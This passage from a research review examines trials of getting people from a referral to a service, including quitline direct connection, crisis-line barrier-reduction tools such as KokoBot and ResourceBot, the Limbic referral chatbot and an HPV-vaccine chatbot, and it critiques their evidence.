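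MD Anderson (2013), the cancer centre that led the study, announced that directly connected smokers were 13 times more likely to enrol. That is accurate, but the ratio is so high partly because hardly anyone enrolled after getting a card. The absolute difference is 7.2 percentage points, or one more enrolment for about every 14 smokers connected directly. In a clinic with 1,000 smokers, 78 would enrol if connected directly, compared with 6 if given a card.

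This is a demanding test because it counts every identified smoker. Counting only smokers who agreed to a call would have made the Connect figure much higher, but it would have described a more motivated group, as with people who accept deposit contracts. However, the overall percentages do not show how many people were lost at each step. Some smokers declined the offer, others presumably missed the quitline's call, and busy staff may not have made the offer to everyone.

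The method worked even better in clinics for low-income patients. *The Ask-Advise-Connect approach for smokers in a safety net* (2013) reports a similar trial, in which 14.7% of smokers enrolled when connected directly, compared with 0.5% when given a card. Piñeiro, Vidrine and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation of Ask-Advise-Connect in a Safety Net Healthcare System*, followed 13 such clinics for 34 months of routine use, and 11.8% of smokers enrolled. This study had no comparison clinics handing out cards, but it suggests that enrolment stays high once the original trial team is no longer closely involved.

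People who enroll do not necessarily quit smoking. *Promoting nurse‐led behaviour change interventions to prevent cardiovascular disease in disadvantaged communities*, a review that includes the 34-month study, reports that biochemical tests showed far fewer people had stopped smoking than said they had.

Direct referral has also failed to help some smokers quit. *Comparative effectiveness of post-discharge strategies for hospitalized smokers*, the protocol for a later trial, cites two studies in which staff referred hospital patients to a quitline without using the electronic health record, and quit rates were no better than with usual care. These results are consistent with the clinic trials, because more patients could have enrolled without more of them quitting. They show that successfully connecting patients to a service can leave the final outcome unchanged.

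### Removing a step compared with prompting someone to take it

A planning prompt works only if the person later notices that the planned time has come and makes the call, whereas with a direct connection the service calls them. This should help people who forget or put things off, and perhaps those who are afraid to ring a stranger. Removing the need to call may therefore raise follow-through more than prompting someone to call.

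The quitline trials come closest to testing this, since staff at the card clinics also encouraged smokers to call. But that was a weak prompt, because nobody asked those smokers to choose a time or sent them a reminder. A fair test would randomise people with the same referral to a good planning prompt, a direct connection or both, and none of the trials described so far did this.

A rougher comparison uses the measure from the section on planning prompts, the share of people who would otherwise not have gone but did.

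| Trial | Method | Without it | With it | Share of non-completers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, 2013 | Prompt to write down the appointment | 6.2% | 7.2% | 1% |
| Flu vaccination, 2011 | Prompt to write down a date and time | 33.1% | 37.3% | 6% |
| Quitline, family practices, 2013 | Quitline calls the smoker | 0.6% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Quitline, low-income clinics, 2013 | Quitline calls the smoker | 0.5% | 14.7% | 14% |
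| HIV test in Malawi, 2024 | Booked appointment and reminder call | 11% | 27% | 18% |

Direct connection worked best here, in settings where few people would have contacted the service on their own. Prompts had little effect in the colonoscopy trial, where the starting rate was also low. But a colonoscopy is unpleasant and takes most of a day, while enrolling with a quitline takes one phone call, so the difference in results may partly reflect the task. The men in Malawi also chose their own time and place and received a reminder, so their result combines at least three methods. The results in the table are consistent with the claim, but they don't isolate the effect of removing a step.

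The timing of a connection may also matter. Kim and colleagues studied a Seoul hospital that referred people to a community centre only after its own case management, and only 40.2% of those who accepted help went on to register. Connecting people at the start might lose fewer of them, although the case management may also have prepared some to accept the connection.

The benefit of direct connection depends on what the extra people it reaches do next. In the invented service from the first section, 70 of 100 people accept a referral, 42 of them ring the service and about 29 attend. Suppose the service instead rings all 70 and reaches 60 of them, or 86%, the share who took at least one call in the jail trial. If those 60 include the 42 who would have rung anyway, the service has gained 18 contacts.

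If those 18 attend as often as the others, total attendance rises from 29 to 42. If they attend half as often, it rises to about 36, hardly more than the 35 that a planning prompt might achieve at best. People who would not have called on their own are probably less committed, so the lower figure seems the safer guess. Direct connection still looks at least as good as a prompt, but its advantage in attendance could be modest.

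Passing a person's details to a service can also backfire. Someone who expects a call may not ring the service themselves, and if the call never comes, they are worse off than if they had only been given a card with the number. The agent should therefore give them the number too, and check a few days later whether the service has been in touch. If it hasn't, the agent can send the details again or help the person ring.

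### Consent, privacy and room at the service

A clinic needs its patients' agreement before it enrols them. *Quitting the quitline* describes the Ohio version of Ask-Advise-Connect, in which a medical assistant asks whether a smoker is interested in quitting within 30 days and refers only those who are. An agent needs at least as clear an agreement. "Shall I get you some help?" is too vague, because the user may expect a web link and get a telephone call. A better question would name the service and say which of the user's details it would receive and when it would call.

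A user may also agree to a call just to end an awkward exchange. This may happen with planning prompts too, but here it leads to a call from a stranger rather than a forgotten plan. Letting people cancel easily would protect them and save the service some wasted calls.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle for a chatbot than for a hospital. A hospital already has the patient's name and number, and in the later quitline trial these are sent over a secure link that complies with HIPAA, the American law on health information. A chatbot may have neither, so it has to ask for them before it can connect someone to a service, and that person may have chosen the chatbot because it was anonymous.

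A follow-up call can reveal to others that someone has sought help. A voicemail from a mental health clinic, for example, may endanger a person who shares a phone with an abusive partner. The agent can ask which number is safe, when to call and whether the caller may leave a message. If the person doesn't want to give any details, the agent can offer to call the service during the conversation, where the technology and the service allow it.

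Follow-up and direct connection do not help if the service is full. If a clinic can see 50 new patients a month and already has 50, an agent that books another 20 will lengthen the wait without increasing the number seen. A trial that follows only the agent's users could report a success even though the extra patients had displaced others. This is less of a problem for a quitline, where an extra client needs a few telephone calls, than for a psychotherapy service, where each one may need months of a therapist's time.

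Easy booking can also waste appointments. If only 35% of the 20 extra people attend, 13 appointments go unused unless the clinic overbooks or fills them at short notice. Before connecting anyone, an agent's operator should find out how many referrals the service can take and how soon it can see people. If the first free appointment is six weeks away, the agent should tell the user before they agree to it, and tell them where to get help in the meantime.

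## Automated agents that refer people to crisis lines

Crisis lines take calls and messages without an appointment, so an agent that refers someone to one has nothing to book. If the user is anonymous, the agent also has no details to pass on. It can still ask what is stopping the person from contacting the line and try to address it, a short exchange that researchers call a barrier reduction intervention. This suits people who doubt or refuse a referral, who get little help from a planning prompt. For example, a man who thinks a crisis line will send the police to his door may change his mind when he learns how rarely that happens.

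The best-known trial of this method found that more people reported using a crisis service. A later trial, which recorded clicks, found no increase. Both used scripted software, and no published trial appears to have tested whether a language-model agent gets more people to contact a crisis line.

### How the Koko trial worked

Koko was an app on which strangers helped each other see stressful situations differently. A scripted agent called KokoBot guided them through this process on messaging services such as Facebook Messenger. Users were anonymous, but in a separate survey their average age was 18 and 65% were female.

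Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, studied 39,450 people who signed up over six weeks in 2017. The software randomly assigned each person to the treatment or control group when they created an account. Of these people, 29,304 later wrote a post.

Machine-learning classifiers checked every post for signs that someone might be at risk of serious, imminent physical harm from themselves or an abuser. If the classifiers' confidence was below 95%, three trained moderators reviewed the post, usually within two minutes. The trial compared the 1,580 people flagged this way, 775 in the treatment group and 805 in the control group.

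KokoBot messaged each participant straight away and asked what was troubling them. If they named a serious problem such as suicidal thoughts, it also asked about earlier attempts and current plans. As soon as the answers indicated high risk, it stopped asking and showed crisis resources. Everyone in both groups received a list of resources for their country and problem, such as the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. People in the control group then went back to using the app.

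The treatment group got one more question: "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Those who chose "very likely" also went back to the app, because the researchers did not want to delay anyone who was ready to seek help. The others saw a menu of five common objections and could tap any to read a short reply. Someone worried about the police could read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. Users also read in the replies that others had felt the same way.

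The researchers based the menu on the reasons earlier users had given for avoiding crisis resources. One of the most common, at 13% of the 245 answers analysed, was that the person wasn't really in danger and could handle things alone, but the researchers left it out. This was a sensible precaution, since a few sentences of fact cannot settle whether someone is in danger, and suggesting that a user was wrong might have put them off. Because of this omission, the trial did not test an answer to the reason Lifeline callers gave most often (see the first section).

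### What Koko users reported

Five hours later, the app invited everyone to report in a follow-up survey whether they had tried any of the resources. Only 652 people (41.3%) answered, typically about 11 hours after seeing the list. Among them, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had used a resource, a difference of 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 17).

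Counting everyone who did not answer as a non-user lowers the rates to 20.5% and 16.1%. The gain is then 4.4 points, or one more person using a crisis resource for every 23 flagged. (The paper reports a risk ratio of 1.20 for this comparison, but its percentages give 1.27.) If all 1,580 flagged people had received the extra messages, a gain of that size would mean about 70 more people using a crisis resource, at almost no cost. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because some people did not answer.

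Few people in either group reported calling a hotline. In the treatment group, 5.2% named a suicide hotline and 18.5% a crisis text line, compared with 4.6% and 14.4% in the control group. Many others did not say what they had used. A text service may be an easier next step for someone who is already typing.

Among people in the treatment group who answered the follow-up, 21.8% had said they were very likely to use the resources. Of these, 69.0% later reported using one, compared with 43.3% of the rest. People's predictions are therefore informative, but an agent should not treat "not likely" as a final refusal.

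The reluctant users could choose more than one objection:

| Objection | Share of reluctant users |
|---|---|
| Only wanted to chat | 53.1% |
| Worried that someone would call the police | 42.5% |
| Found their thoughts too intense to share | 30.7% |
| Distrusted professionals | 19.7% |
| Had no phone | 13.7% |

An agent can use facts to correct an exaggerated fear of the police, but not to correct a wish to chat, which is a preference. It could reply that a crisis text line also offers a chat, with a trained person, but that may not appeal to someone who wanted to talk with people their own age.

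The effect on reluctant users may have been larger than the average effect, because the fifth of the treatment group who answered "very likely" never saw the menu. The control group was not asked the likelihood question, so reluctant users in the two groups can't be compared directly. If 21.8% of the control group would also have answered "very likely", and 69.0% of those people used a resource, then about 32% of the other controls must have used one to give the overall rate of 39.8%. The rate among reluctant users in the treatment group would then be about 12 points higher. This estimate assumes that asking the question had no effect by itself.

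### Doubts about the Koko result

That assumption may be wrong. The treatment combined a question with information, and the question may have had its own effect, although the most reliable trials of the question-behaviour effect found little sign of one. Jaroszewski and colleagues also found that people's use of crisis resources did not depend on which objections they explored or how many. If the replies caused the gain, people who explored more of them might be expected to use the resources more, but the numbers were too small to rule out such a link.

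It is also unclear how many people read a reply. The paper reports that 78.2% of the reluctant users explored at least one, but this figure is probably a mistake. It is identical to the share of the treatment group who were reluctant, and no whole number of the about 254 reluctant users comes to 78.2%.

Users reported the outcome themselves, to the same app that had urged them to seek help. Some may have said yes to give the expected answer, and others may have counted opening a link as trying a resource. This is a serious concern because, of the people who told KokoBot that it had flagged them by mistake, 40.7% later reported using a crisis resource, about the same as in the control group as a whole.

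Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people were in crisis but denied it for the same reasons that people avoid help. Based on a test of the classifiers, they expected only about 9.5% of flags to be false. But false flags make up a larger share of all flags when real crises are rarer. In the test, the classifiers caught 64% of crisis posts and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. If 55 of every 1,000 people who post were in crisis, the classifiers would flag 35 of them and 19 of the other 945, so about a third of the flags would be false.

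The moderators probably caught some of these mistakes, but 34.5% of the flagged users said they were not in crisis or had written about someone else. If many of them were right, it is harder to believe that so many users went on to contact a crisis service.

Morris co-founded Koko, a for-profit company, so he had an interest in a good result. The trial was registered, but the entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Brief Online Help-seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention* describes it in the past tense. The researchers therefore probably wrote the entry after the trial, and if so, it doesn't show that they chose the outcome in advance.

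Morris also worked with Cohen, Dobias and Schleider on a related randomised test, *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (2023), which embedded a single-session intervention in social media. According to *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024), the intervention also increased reported use of crisis resources. This gives the Koko result some support, but it does not come from an independent team and has the same weakness of relying on self-reports.

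### A Dutch trial that recorded clicks

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tested the idea without relying on self-reports. The Dutch national helpline, 113 Suicide Prevention, has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people complete it each month, and 70% score in the severe range. Fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

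The researchers recruited 1,222 visitors with severe scores who had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose their main reason for this from a list. Half then read a message that responded to that reason, with a quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors. The other half read the helpline's usual general advice.

At the end, everyone could click "exit" or "helpline". Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who got a tailored message clicked "helpline", compared with 35.7% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +4 percentage points. This makes a gain of nine points, as in the Koko follow-up, very unlikely, but it doesn't quite rule out a gain of four. An analysis that estimated the missing outcomes gave the same result.

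Both groups had answered questions about how likely they were to contact the helpline and what was stopping them, so the trial isolates the effect of the tailored message. Together with the Koko trial, it suggests that asking people these questions may matter more than the message they get in response. However, the trials also differed in timing, since Koko asked people what they had done over several hours, while the Dutch trial recorded a choice made within minutes.

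People who read a tailored message did say they were more likely to contact the helpline later, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Some may have done so, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check. The school trial in the first section showed that stronger intentions do not guarantee that people receive more help.

About a third of each group clicked through to the helpline, whereas fewer than a tenth of ordinary test-takers visit its contact page. Study volunteers may be more willing to seek help, but the trial also put the helpline one click away, on a page with only one other option. If that explains the higher rate, the design of the last step matters more than a well-written reply, which would fit the previous section's results for direct connection.

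### ResourceBot and its missing calls

ResourceBot delivered a barrier reduction intervention through a phone app. Coppersmith and colleagues recruited 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week, using Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For two weeks, the app sent them six short surveys a day that asked about suicidal thoughts. If someone rated their suicidal intent above 1 on a 0-to-10 scale, the app sent them ResourceBot, at most once a day.

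ResourceBot asked whether the person was having a hard time, offered services to call or text, asked what might stop them from using one, and responded to their reason. The app sent it 221 times to 36 people. They opened it and submitted a response 87% of the time, but many skipped most of the questions:

| Step | Number of times |
|---|---|
| App sent ResourceBot | 221 |
| Person opened it and submitted a response | 192 |
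| Person confirmed having a hard time | 122 |
| Person chose services to call or text | 100 |
| Reluctant person gave a reason for not using them | 80 |
| Person answered a follow-up survey an hour later | 165 |
| Person reported using a crisis service since | 0 |

A response rate of 87% is therefore weak evidence that people took in the message. The researchers also paid participants for each survey, and ResourceBot appeared in the same app, so some people may have answered it out of habit.

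The zero refers only to the follow-up surveys. In separate daily surveys, three people each reported using a crisis resource once. One called a crisis line, one went to group therapy, and one could not remember what they had used.

### Why the two results differ so much

In the Koko trial, 48.9% of people who received replies to their objections reported using a crisis resource, compared with 39.8% of the control group, who received no such replies. If ResourceBot's replies had worked as well as Koko's, they would have added only about nine points, which is a small part of the gap between Koko's 48.9% and ResourceBot's zero. The bigger question is why the two groups used crisis services at such different rates.

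The most convincing explanation is that the users differed. Koko's users were mostly young people who had come to the app to write about a stressful situation. ResourceBot's users were 35 years old on average and had signed up for paid research. A third of them had called a crisis line before, and they rated its helpfulness at an average of 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 5. Two-thirds of all participants thought that crisis lines would not help them. Barrier reduction works by correcting misconceptions, but someone who has called a crisis line and found it useless doesn't have a misconception that a few sentences can correct.

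The follow-up periods also differed. ResourceBot's survey arrived an hour after the person responded, while Koko's users typically answered after 11 hours. Someone who waited several hours to text a crisis line would count as having used it in Koko's study but not in ResourceBot's.

A low threshold probably contributed. In a pilot study with eight people, the app sent ResourceBot only for ratings above 3, which happened only twice in 369 surveys. The researchers lowered the threshold so that more people would see the tool. As a result, some people received crisis numbers when they did not feel they were in a crisis. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because among people with higher intent and those with lower intent alike, most who answered said they were not likely or only somewhat likely to use the services.

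People may have tired of the repeated messages, since 28 of the 35 who responded did so more than once. The replies never changed, and someone could see them many times despite the limit of one a day. But people were unenthusiastic from the start. The first time they received ResourceBot, 19 of the 35 skipped the opening question, and none said they were very likely to use a service.

A result of zero is also not very informative with so few people. If 8% of people like these would use a crisis service after ResourceBot, a sample of 35 would still include no users about 5% of the time. Use also appears to have been rare in general, with three reports in 679 daily surveys, or about 0.4% of days. At that rate, we would expect less than one use in 165 follow-up surveys, even if each had covered a whole day.

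The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether ResourceBot raised, lowered or had no effect on the use of crisis services. It does show that people can reply to an agent, find it easy to use (they rated its usability at about 76 out of 100) and still not contact anyone. Replies and satisfaction scores therefore do not show that people completed a referral.

### Search adverts, clicks and calls

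The ResourceBot app also contained a list of crisis services that participants could open at any time. On 199 occasions they picked a service to read about, but they reported contacting one only a handful of times. Search adverts can make the same referral, although they aren't conversational agents. They also make the gap between looking and calling easier to measure, because advertising software counts both.

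In the first of two studies in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023), an advert appeared for 16 days in 2019 when people in the United States searched for terms related to suicide. It led to a simple page with a link to the national hotline. Google showed the advert 16,505 times, and people clicked it 664 times and made 101 calls, or about 40 clicks and six calls per 1,000 showings. Each call cost $13.57.

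These calls are a better outcome measure than clicks, but the study had no control group. Google often displays the hotline's number above the search results, so some callers would presumably have found it without the advert. If half of them would have, each additional call would have cost about $27. The researchers compared their results with the average for commercial adverts, which does not show how many people would have called a hotline without this advert.

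The second study, which took place in Australia in 2022, did randomise people. Those who clicked on an advert went either to a general page of support and personal stories or to a version designed for their age group. The study did not compare showing an advert with showing none. The adverts appeared 120,881 times and drew 6,227 clicks, 1,419 of which led to a "conversion". Conversions included tapping a link to call a support service, downloading a file and spending more than two minutes on the site, so 1,419 is not the number of calls or of people who sought help.

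Tailoring the page did not help. Among people who had searched for less explicit terms, such as "feeling so alone", 23.9% of clicks on the general version led to a conversion, compared with 20.3% for the tailored versions. This comparison deserves some caution because the groups, with about 2,840 and 3,390 clicks, were less equal in size than an even random split should produce. Onie and colleagues also registered the trial only afterwards, and the journal warned that this leaves room for outcomes to change. Still, as in the Dutch trial, tailored material did no better than a general version.

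A follow-up trial comes closer to testing barrier reduction. *Using Optimised Google Ads Campaign to Reach those Under the Radar* (Onie and Larsen, 2024) describes an Australian trial with people who had not sought professional or social help in the previous six months. The trial compared messages that responded to common barriers with a generic message encouraging people to seek help. According to its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry (ANZCTR), the project was also meant to give people easy access to help. The trial was still running in 2024, and no results appear to have been published.

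In the project's Indonesian pilot, 85% of people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts reached out for help. Onie and Larsen counted searching for a psychologist as reaching out, along with calling a hotline or starting a WhatsApp conversation with a peer. The pilot had no control group, and there are no separate figures for each action, so the 85% cannot be compared with the share of people who call a crisis line.

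### No trials yet with language models

Koko used machine learning to flag posts, but people wrote its replies in advance, as they did for the other tools described here. As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a language-model agent and measured whether they then contacted a crisis line.

The closest randomised trial, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025), assigned 160 adults to one of two versions of Woebot, a self-help program for mood and anxiety. One version included generative AI and the other followed fixed rules. The trial lasted two weeks and examined safety and user experience, so it cannot show whether either version led more people to a crisis service.

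Other recent work studies how agents refer people but does not measure this outcome in a randomised trial. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, set up a system to detect suicide risk in conversations with a generative chatbot and involve human clinicians. Their implementation study can show whether such a system is workable, but not whether it gets more people to help than a simpler one. *Please Reach Out* (2026) is one of several audits of the referrals that language models write. These audits do not follow real users afterwards.

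A language model could improve on Koko's menu by responding to objections that no designer had anticipated and by asking a follow-up question when its first reply missed the point. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis. Some did so because they had no access to a professional, and others because they feared burdening someone. Koko's menu had no reply to that fear, but a language model could explain that crisis counsellors are there to take such calls, and it could offer to help the person write a first message.

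But a more flexible reply may be wrong. Koko's designers could check every sentence about the police before any user read it, whereas a language model might falsely assure someone that a crisis line will never send help without consent. People might also enjoy chatting with a language model so much that they see less reason to contact anyone else. More than half of Koko's reluctant users just wanted to chat, and they could do that with a language model for as long as they liked. Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered human connection essential in a crisis, and concluded that agents should serve as bridges to other people. No one has yet tested whether a better conversation with an agent makes someone more likely to contact another person.

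## Automated agents that lead people into booked care

Crisis lines are usually anonymous, so researchers can rarely check whether the people an agent refers get through. Services that book appointments keep records of who comes. Several studies have used these records to test agents, but most combined the agent with reminders or easier booking, which makes it hard to tell what the conversation contributed.

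### A chatbot in place of a referral form

People in England can refer themselves to the National Health Service's talking-therapy programme, often by filling in a form on a local service's website. Limbic, a London company, sells these services a chatbot that can also take self-referrals. It appears when someone visits the website, checks whether they are eligible and collects their details. It then invites them to answer questions about their symptoms, and a clinician can read the answers before the first assessment.

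In 2024, Habicht and colleagues compared 14 services that had adopted the chatbot with 14 that had not. According to The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, an independent review, the researchers chose comparison services that used an online form, the closest alternative to a chatbot. They also matched the two groups on number of referrals, recovery rates and waiting times. They counted referrals in the three months before the chatbot's launch and the three months after.

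| Services | Referrals before | Referrals after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot | 30,690 | 36,070 | 17.5% |
| Matched, with an online form | 30,425 | 32,240 | 6.0% |

Habicht and colleagues give the first increase as 15%, apparently because they divided it by the later total instead of the earlier one. If referrals to the chatbot services had grown by only 6%, those services would have received about 3,550 fewer referrals in total, or roughly 85 fewer per service each month.

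Matching is weaker than randomisation because each service chose whether to adopt the chatbot. A manager who buys one may also be improving the website or advertising for patients. Members of Limbic's team co-wrote the study and have an interest in a good result. The Mental Elf describes the study's figures as total referrals, but Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, describes them as self-referrals. If Sin is right, some of the extra patients might otherwise have come through their doctor.

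Referrals rose more among minority groups. Among Asian and British Asian people, they rose by 39% at the chatbot services and 8% at the matched services. Among Black and Black British people, the increases were 40% and 4%. Among people who identified as non-binary, referrals rose by 179% at the chatbot services and fell by 5% at the matched services, but this comparison probably involves few people. A rise from 50 referrals to 140, for example, would be an increase of about 180%.

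### What made the chatbot easier to use

Habicht and colleagues also ran an experiment that randomly assigned participants to a personalised chatbot, an interactive chatbot without AI, or a standard web form. The personalised chatbot got the highest scores for user experience, which suggests that people liked the tailored replies as well as the chat format. But participants were only imagining that they needed therapy, so the experiment cannot show which version would produce the most real referrals.

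The researchers also analysed 42,332 comments that patients left after referring themselves. Many found the chatbot convenient. Patients from gender minorities were more likely than others to mention the absence of a human, and Asian and Black patients were more likely than white patients to mention realising they needed treatment. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, a post by the researchers, presents these two themes as the main reasons for the gains among minority groups.

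The comments are weak evidence for that. They averaged 51 characters and came only from people who had reached the end, so they don't show why others gave up. Sin also points out that the web form had no human either. She suggests that the chatbot may instead have kept people company through a long list of difficult questions they might otherwise have abandoned. Counting how many people left the form and the chatbot at each question would help test her idea.

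### From referral to treatment

In 2021–22, 31% of referrals to the English talking-therapy programme ended before treatment began, according to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023). If the 3,550 extra referrals ended before treatment at the same rate, about 2,450 people would have started treatment, but Habicht and colleagues' results do not show whether they did.

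Rollwage and colleagues, who also include Limbic's developers, followed patients further, comparing 21,568 people who entered one of nine services through the chatbot with 43,294 who came by telephone, web form, doctor's referral or another route.

| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Average wait for first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
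| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Recovered by the end of treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

If the chatbot caused the difference in drop-out, one fewer person would drop out for about every 21 who used it. However, patients chose their own route, and those who used the chatbot had slightly milder problems. The researchers adjusted for severity but had no information on the age, ethnicity or motivation of patients who did not use it.

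The recovery figures suggest that the chatbot attracted people who were likely to do well anyway. Such people may also be less likely to drop out. A referral tool seems unlikely to double the recovery rate. Rollwage and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the symptom information that clinicians received in advance. Yet 46.9% of chatbot users who did not provide all of this information recovered, almost 20 percentage points more than among patients from other routes. This figure is rough because only 153 such users finished treatment.

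Rollwage and colleagues reply that a related study found higher recovery rates across whole services that used the chatbot than across matched services that did not. Merely sorting patients by route would not produce that difference. The argument is reasonable, although those services had also chosen to adopt the tool.

Chatbot users could book their own assessment in the service's calendar, but only after answering all the clinical questions. In the same data, those who answered them waited 15.0 days for an assessment, compared with 20.2 days for the 686 who did not. Rollwage and colleagues think direct booking probably explains the shorter wait. Drop-out did not differ significantly between the two groups, so there is no clear sign that booking sooner kept more people in care.

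### A vaccine chatbot for parents

The best randomised evidence for a language-model agent comes from vaccination. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot with Chinese parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. HPV causes nearly all cervical cancer, and families in the study areas had to pay for the vaccine themselves. The chatbot used GPT-4 to answer parents' questions, drawing on a database that public health experts had checked and that included where to go and how to book. Parents could choose replies from an "expert", who gave details and references, or a warmer "nurse".

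The researchers randomised 180 school classes rather than individual parents, so parents in the control group were less likely to hear about the chatbot. Parents in half the classes could use it for two weeks and received a link to it every four days. The other parents received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual promotion (1,377 parents) |
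|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Vaccination booked | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Either | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Parent consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate | 70.9% | 68.1% |

The headline result is a gain of 5.3 percentage points in vaccinations and bookings combined. Official records confirmed the vaccinations, but there were only 17 in the chatbot group and one in the control group. The bookings are less reliable because they rely on parents' own reports, and parents who had received repeated links to a vaccine chatbot may have felt some pressure to say they had booked.

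Hou and colleagues call their analysis intention-to-treat, but it leaves out 633 of the 3,304 parents they randomised, mostly because the researchers could not match them or follow them up. If none of the missing parents booked or vaccinated, the rates would be 5.7% and 1.5%, a gain of 4.3 points, which is still sizeable for two weeks.

It is much less certain that the conversation caused this result. The chatbot group received information, regular reminders and a new way to ask questions, while the control group received none of these. Sending the control group a link to an ordinary information page every four days would have separated the effect of the chatbot from that of the reminders.

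The paper's figures give some reason to suspect that the reminders, rather than the conversation, caused most of the effect. The researchers could confirm that 1,051 parents in the chatbot group had talked with it, and 69 of them (6.6%) booked or vaccinated. Of the other 243 parents in the group, 23 (9.5%) did. The difference could be chance, and some of the 243 may have used the chatbot but had records the researchers couldn't match. Still, if the conversation had caused most of the effect, we would expect the confirmed users to have the higher rate.

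Among the confirmed users, parents who came back more than twice were more likely to book or vaccinate than those who used the chatbot once or twice (9.2% compared with 4.5%). Parents who talked with the nurse were also more likely to do so than those who talked only with the expert (9.6% compared with 5.2%). Repeat use and the nurse may not have caused these differences, because parents who already plan to book have more reason to return with practical questions, and parents chose for themselves whether to talk with the nurse. Asking more than ten questions made no significant difference.

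The chatbot also did not seem to work by changing parents' attitudes. Willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and confidence in the vaccine did not rise significantly more in the chatbot group. Parents did score 0.7 points higher on a ten-point knowledge test. Since almost three-quarters of them were willing at the start, the most likely explanation is that the links and answers prompted some willing parents to act. By contrast, the help-seeking programmes in the first section often improved attitudes without changing behaviour.

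### After a hospital stay

Researchers were testing agents with hospital patients long before language models. *Taking the Time to Care* (Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack, 2009) describes an animated nurse at Boston Medical Center that explained discharge instructions on a bedside touchscreen. It went through a printed booklet listing the patient's medicines and follow-up appointments. Patients replied by pressing buttons, and it gave them short tests on what they had understood. If a problem remained, the system alerted a human nurse.

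Nineteen patients tried the agent, for about 40 minutes on average. All of them finished, and 74% said they would rather get their instructions from it than from a doctor or nurse. Many liked that it did not hurry them. The test did not measure whether they kept their appointments.

The team planned a trial with 750 patients. The blog HealthWorks Collective reported that, a month after discharge, patients who had talked with the animated nurse were more likely to know their diagnosis and to have arranged to see their primary care doctor. No full account of those outcomes appears to have been published, so this is weak evidence. Even if the results are right, half an hour of unhurried explanation may have mattered more than the animated character.

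A later project by Jack's team shows how easily an agent can fail outside the hospital. The team asked patients to talk with the virtual nurse on a home computer until their first appointment, about two weeks after discharge. AHRQ's *Virtual Patient Advocate to Reduce Ambulatory Adverse Drug Events* (2011), a summary by the American agency that funded the work, reports that the researchers randomised 47 patients, 24 of them to the virtual nurse. Only four people ever logged in. Many had no internet at home, which would be less of a problem now. But patients at home also had to remember to use the agent, whereas hospital staff had wheeled it to their bedside.

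Text messages avoid that difficulty because they arrive without the patient doing anything. Bressman, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an Automated Text Message–Based Program*, studied texts to patients of a Philadelphia medical practice during the 30 days after they left hospital. The first message asked whether the patient had an appointment in the next two weeks, and if not, staff helped arrange one. Later messages asked whether the patient needed anything. If the patient answered "yes", the practice telephoned, usually the same day.

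The share of hospital discharges followed by an emergency visit or another admission fell from about 20% to 16.5% at the practice that used the texts, and rose from about 15% to almost 20% at a comparison practice one floor away. After adjustment, the odds of either event were 41% lower with the texts. But more than half of the apparent benefit came from the rise at the comparison practice, which the texts could not have caused.

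A randomised trial of the same approach found that the texts did not reduce emergency visits or readmissions, according to mHealthIntelligence's *Text-based virtual care program did not improve post-discharge outcomes*. *Patient Interaction Phenotypes With an Automated SMS Text Message–Based Program* reports that half the patients received a single call from their practice within two working days, and the other half (2,352 patients) received the call and 30 days of texts.

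The call may already have provided most of the help that the texts could offer. In the earlier study, staff used the call to book a follow-up visit and ask about problems with medicines. The result therefore applies to adding texts to a call, not to texting people who would otherwise get no follow-up contact. Patients could write whatever they liked in reply to the software's main question, but it recognized only "yes", "no", "y" and "n". A language model could handle fuller answers, but this trial does not show whether that would keep more people out of hospital. Neither study used attendance at a follow-up visit as its main outcome.

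### Who is ready for a message

Screening programmes have tested simpler messages at different stages. *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing* (2026), an article on bowel-cancer screening, describes two trials in Catalonia. One sent a text to people who had requested and received a home test kit but had not returned it within 14 days. Of those texted, 64.2% completed the test, compared with 53.7% of those who got usual care. The text therefore led almost a quarter of those who would not otherwise have completed the test to do so.

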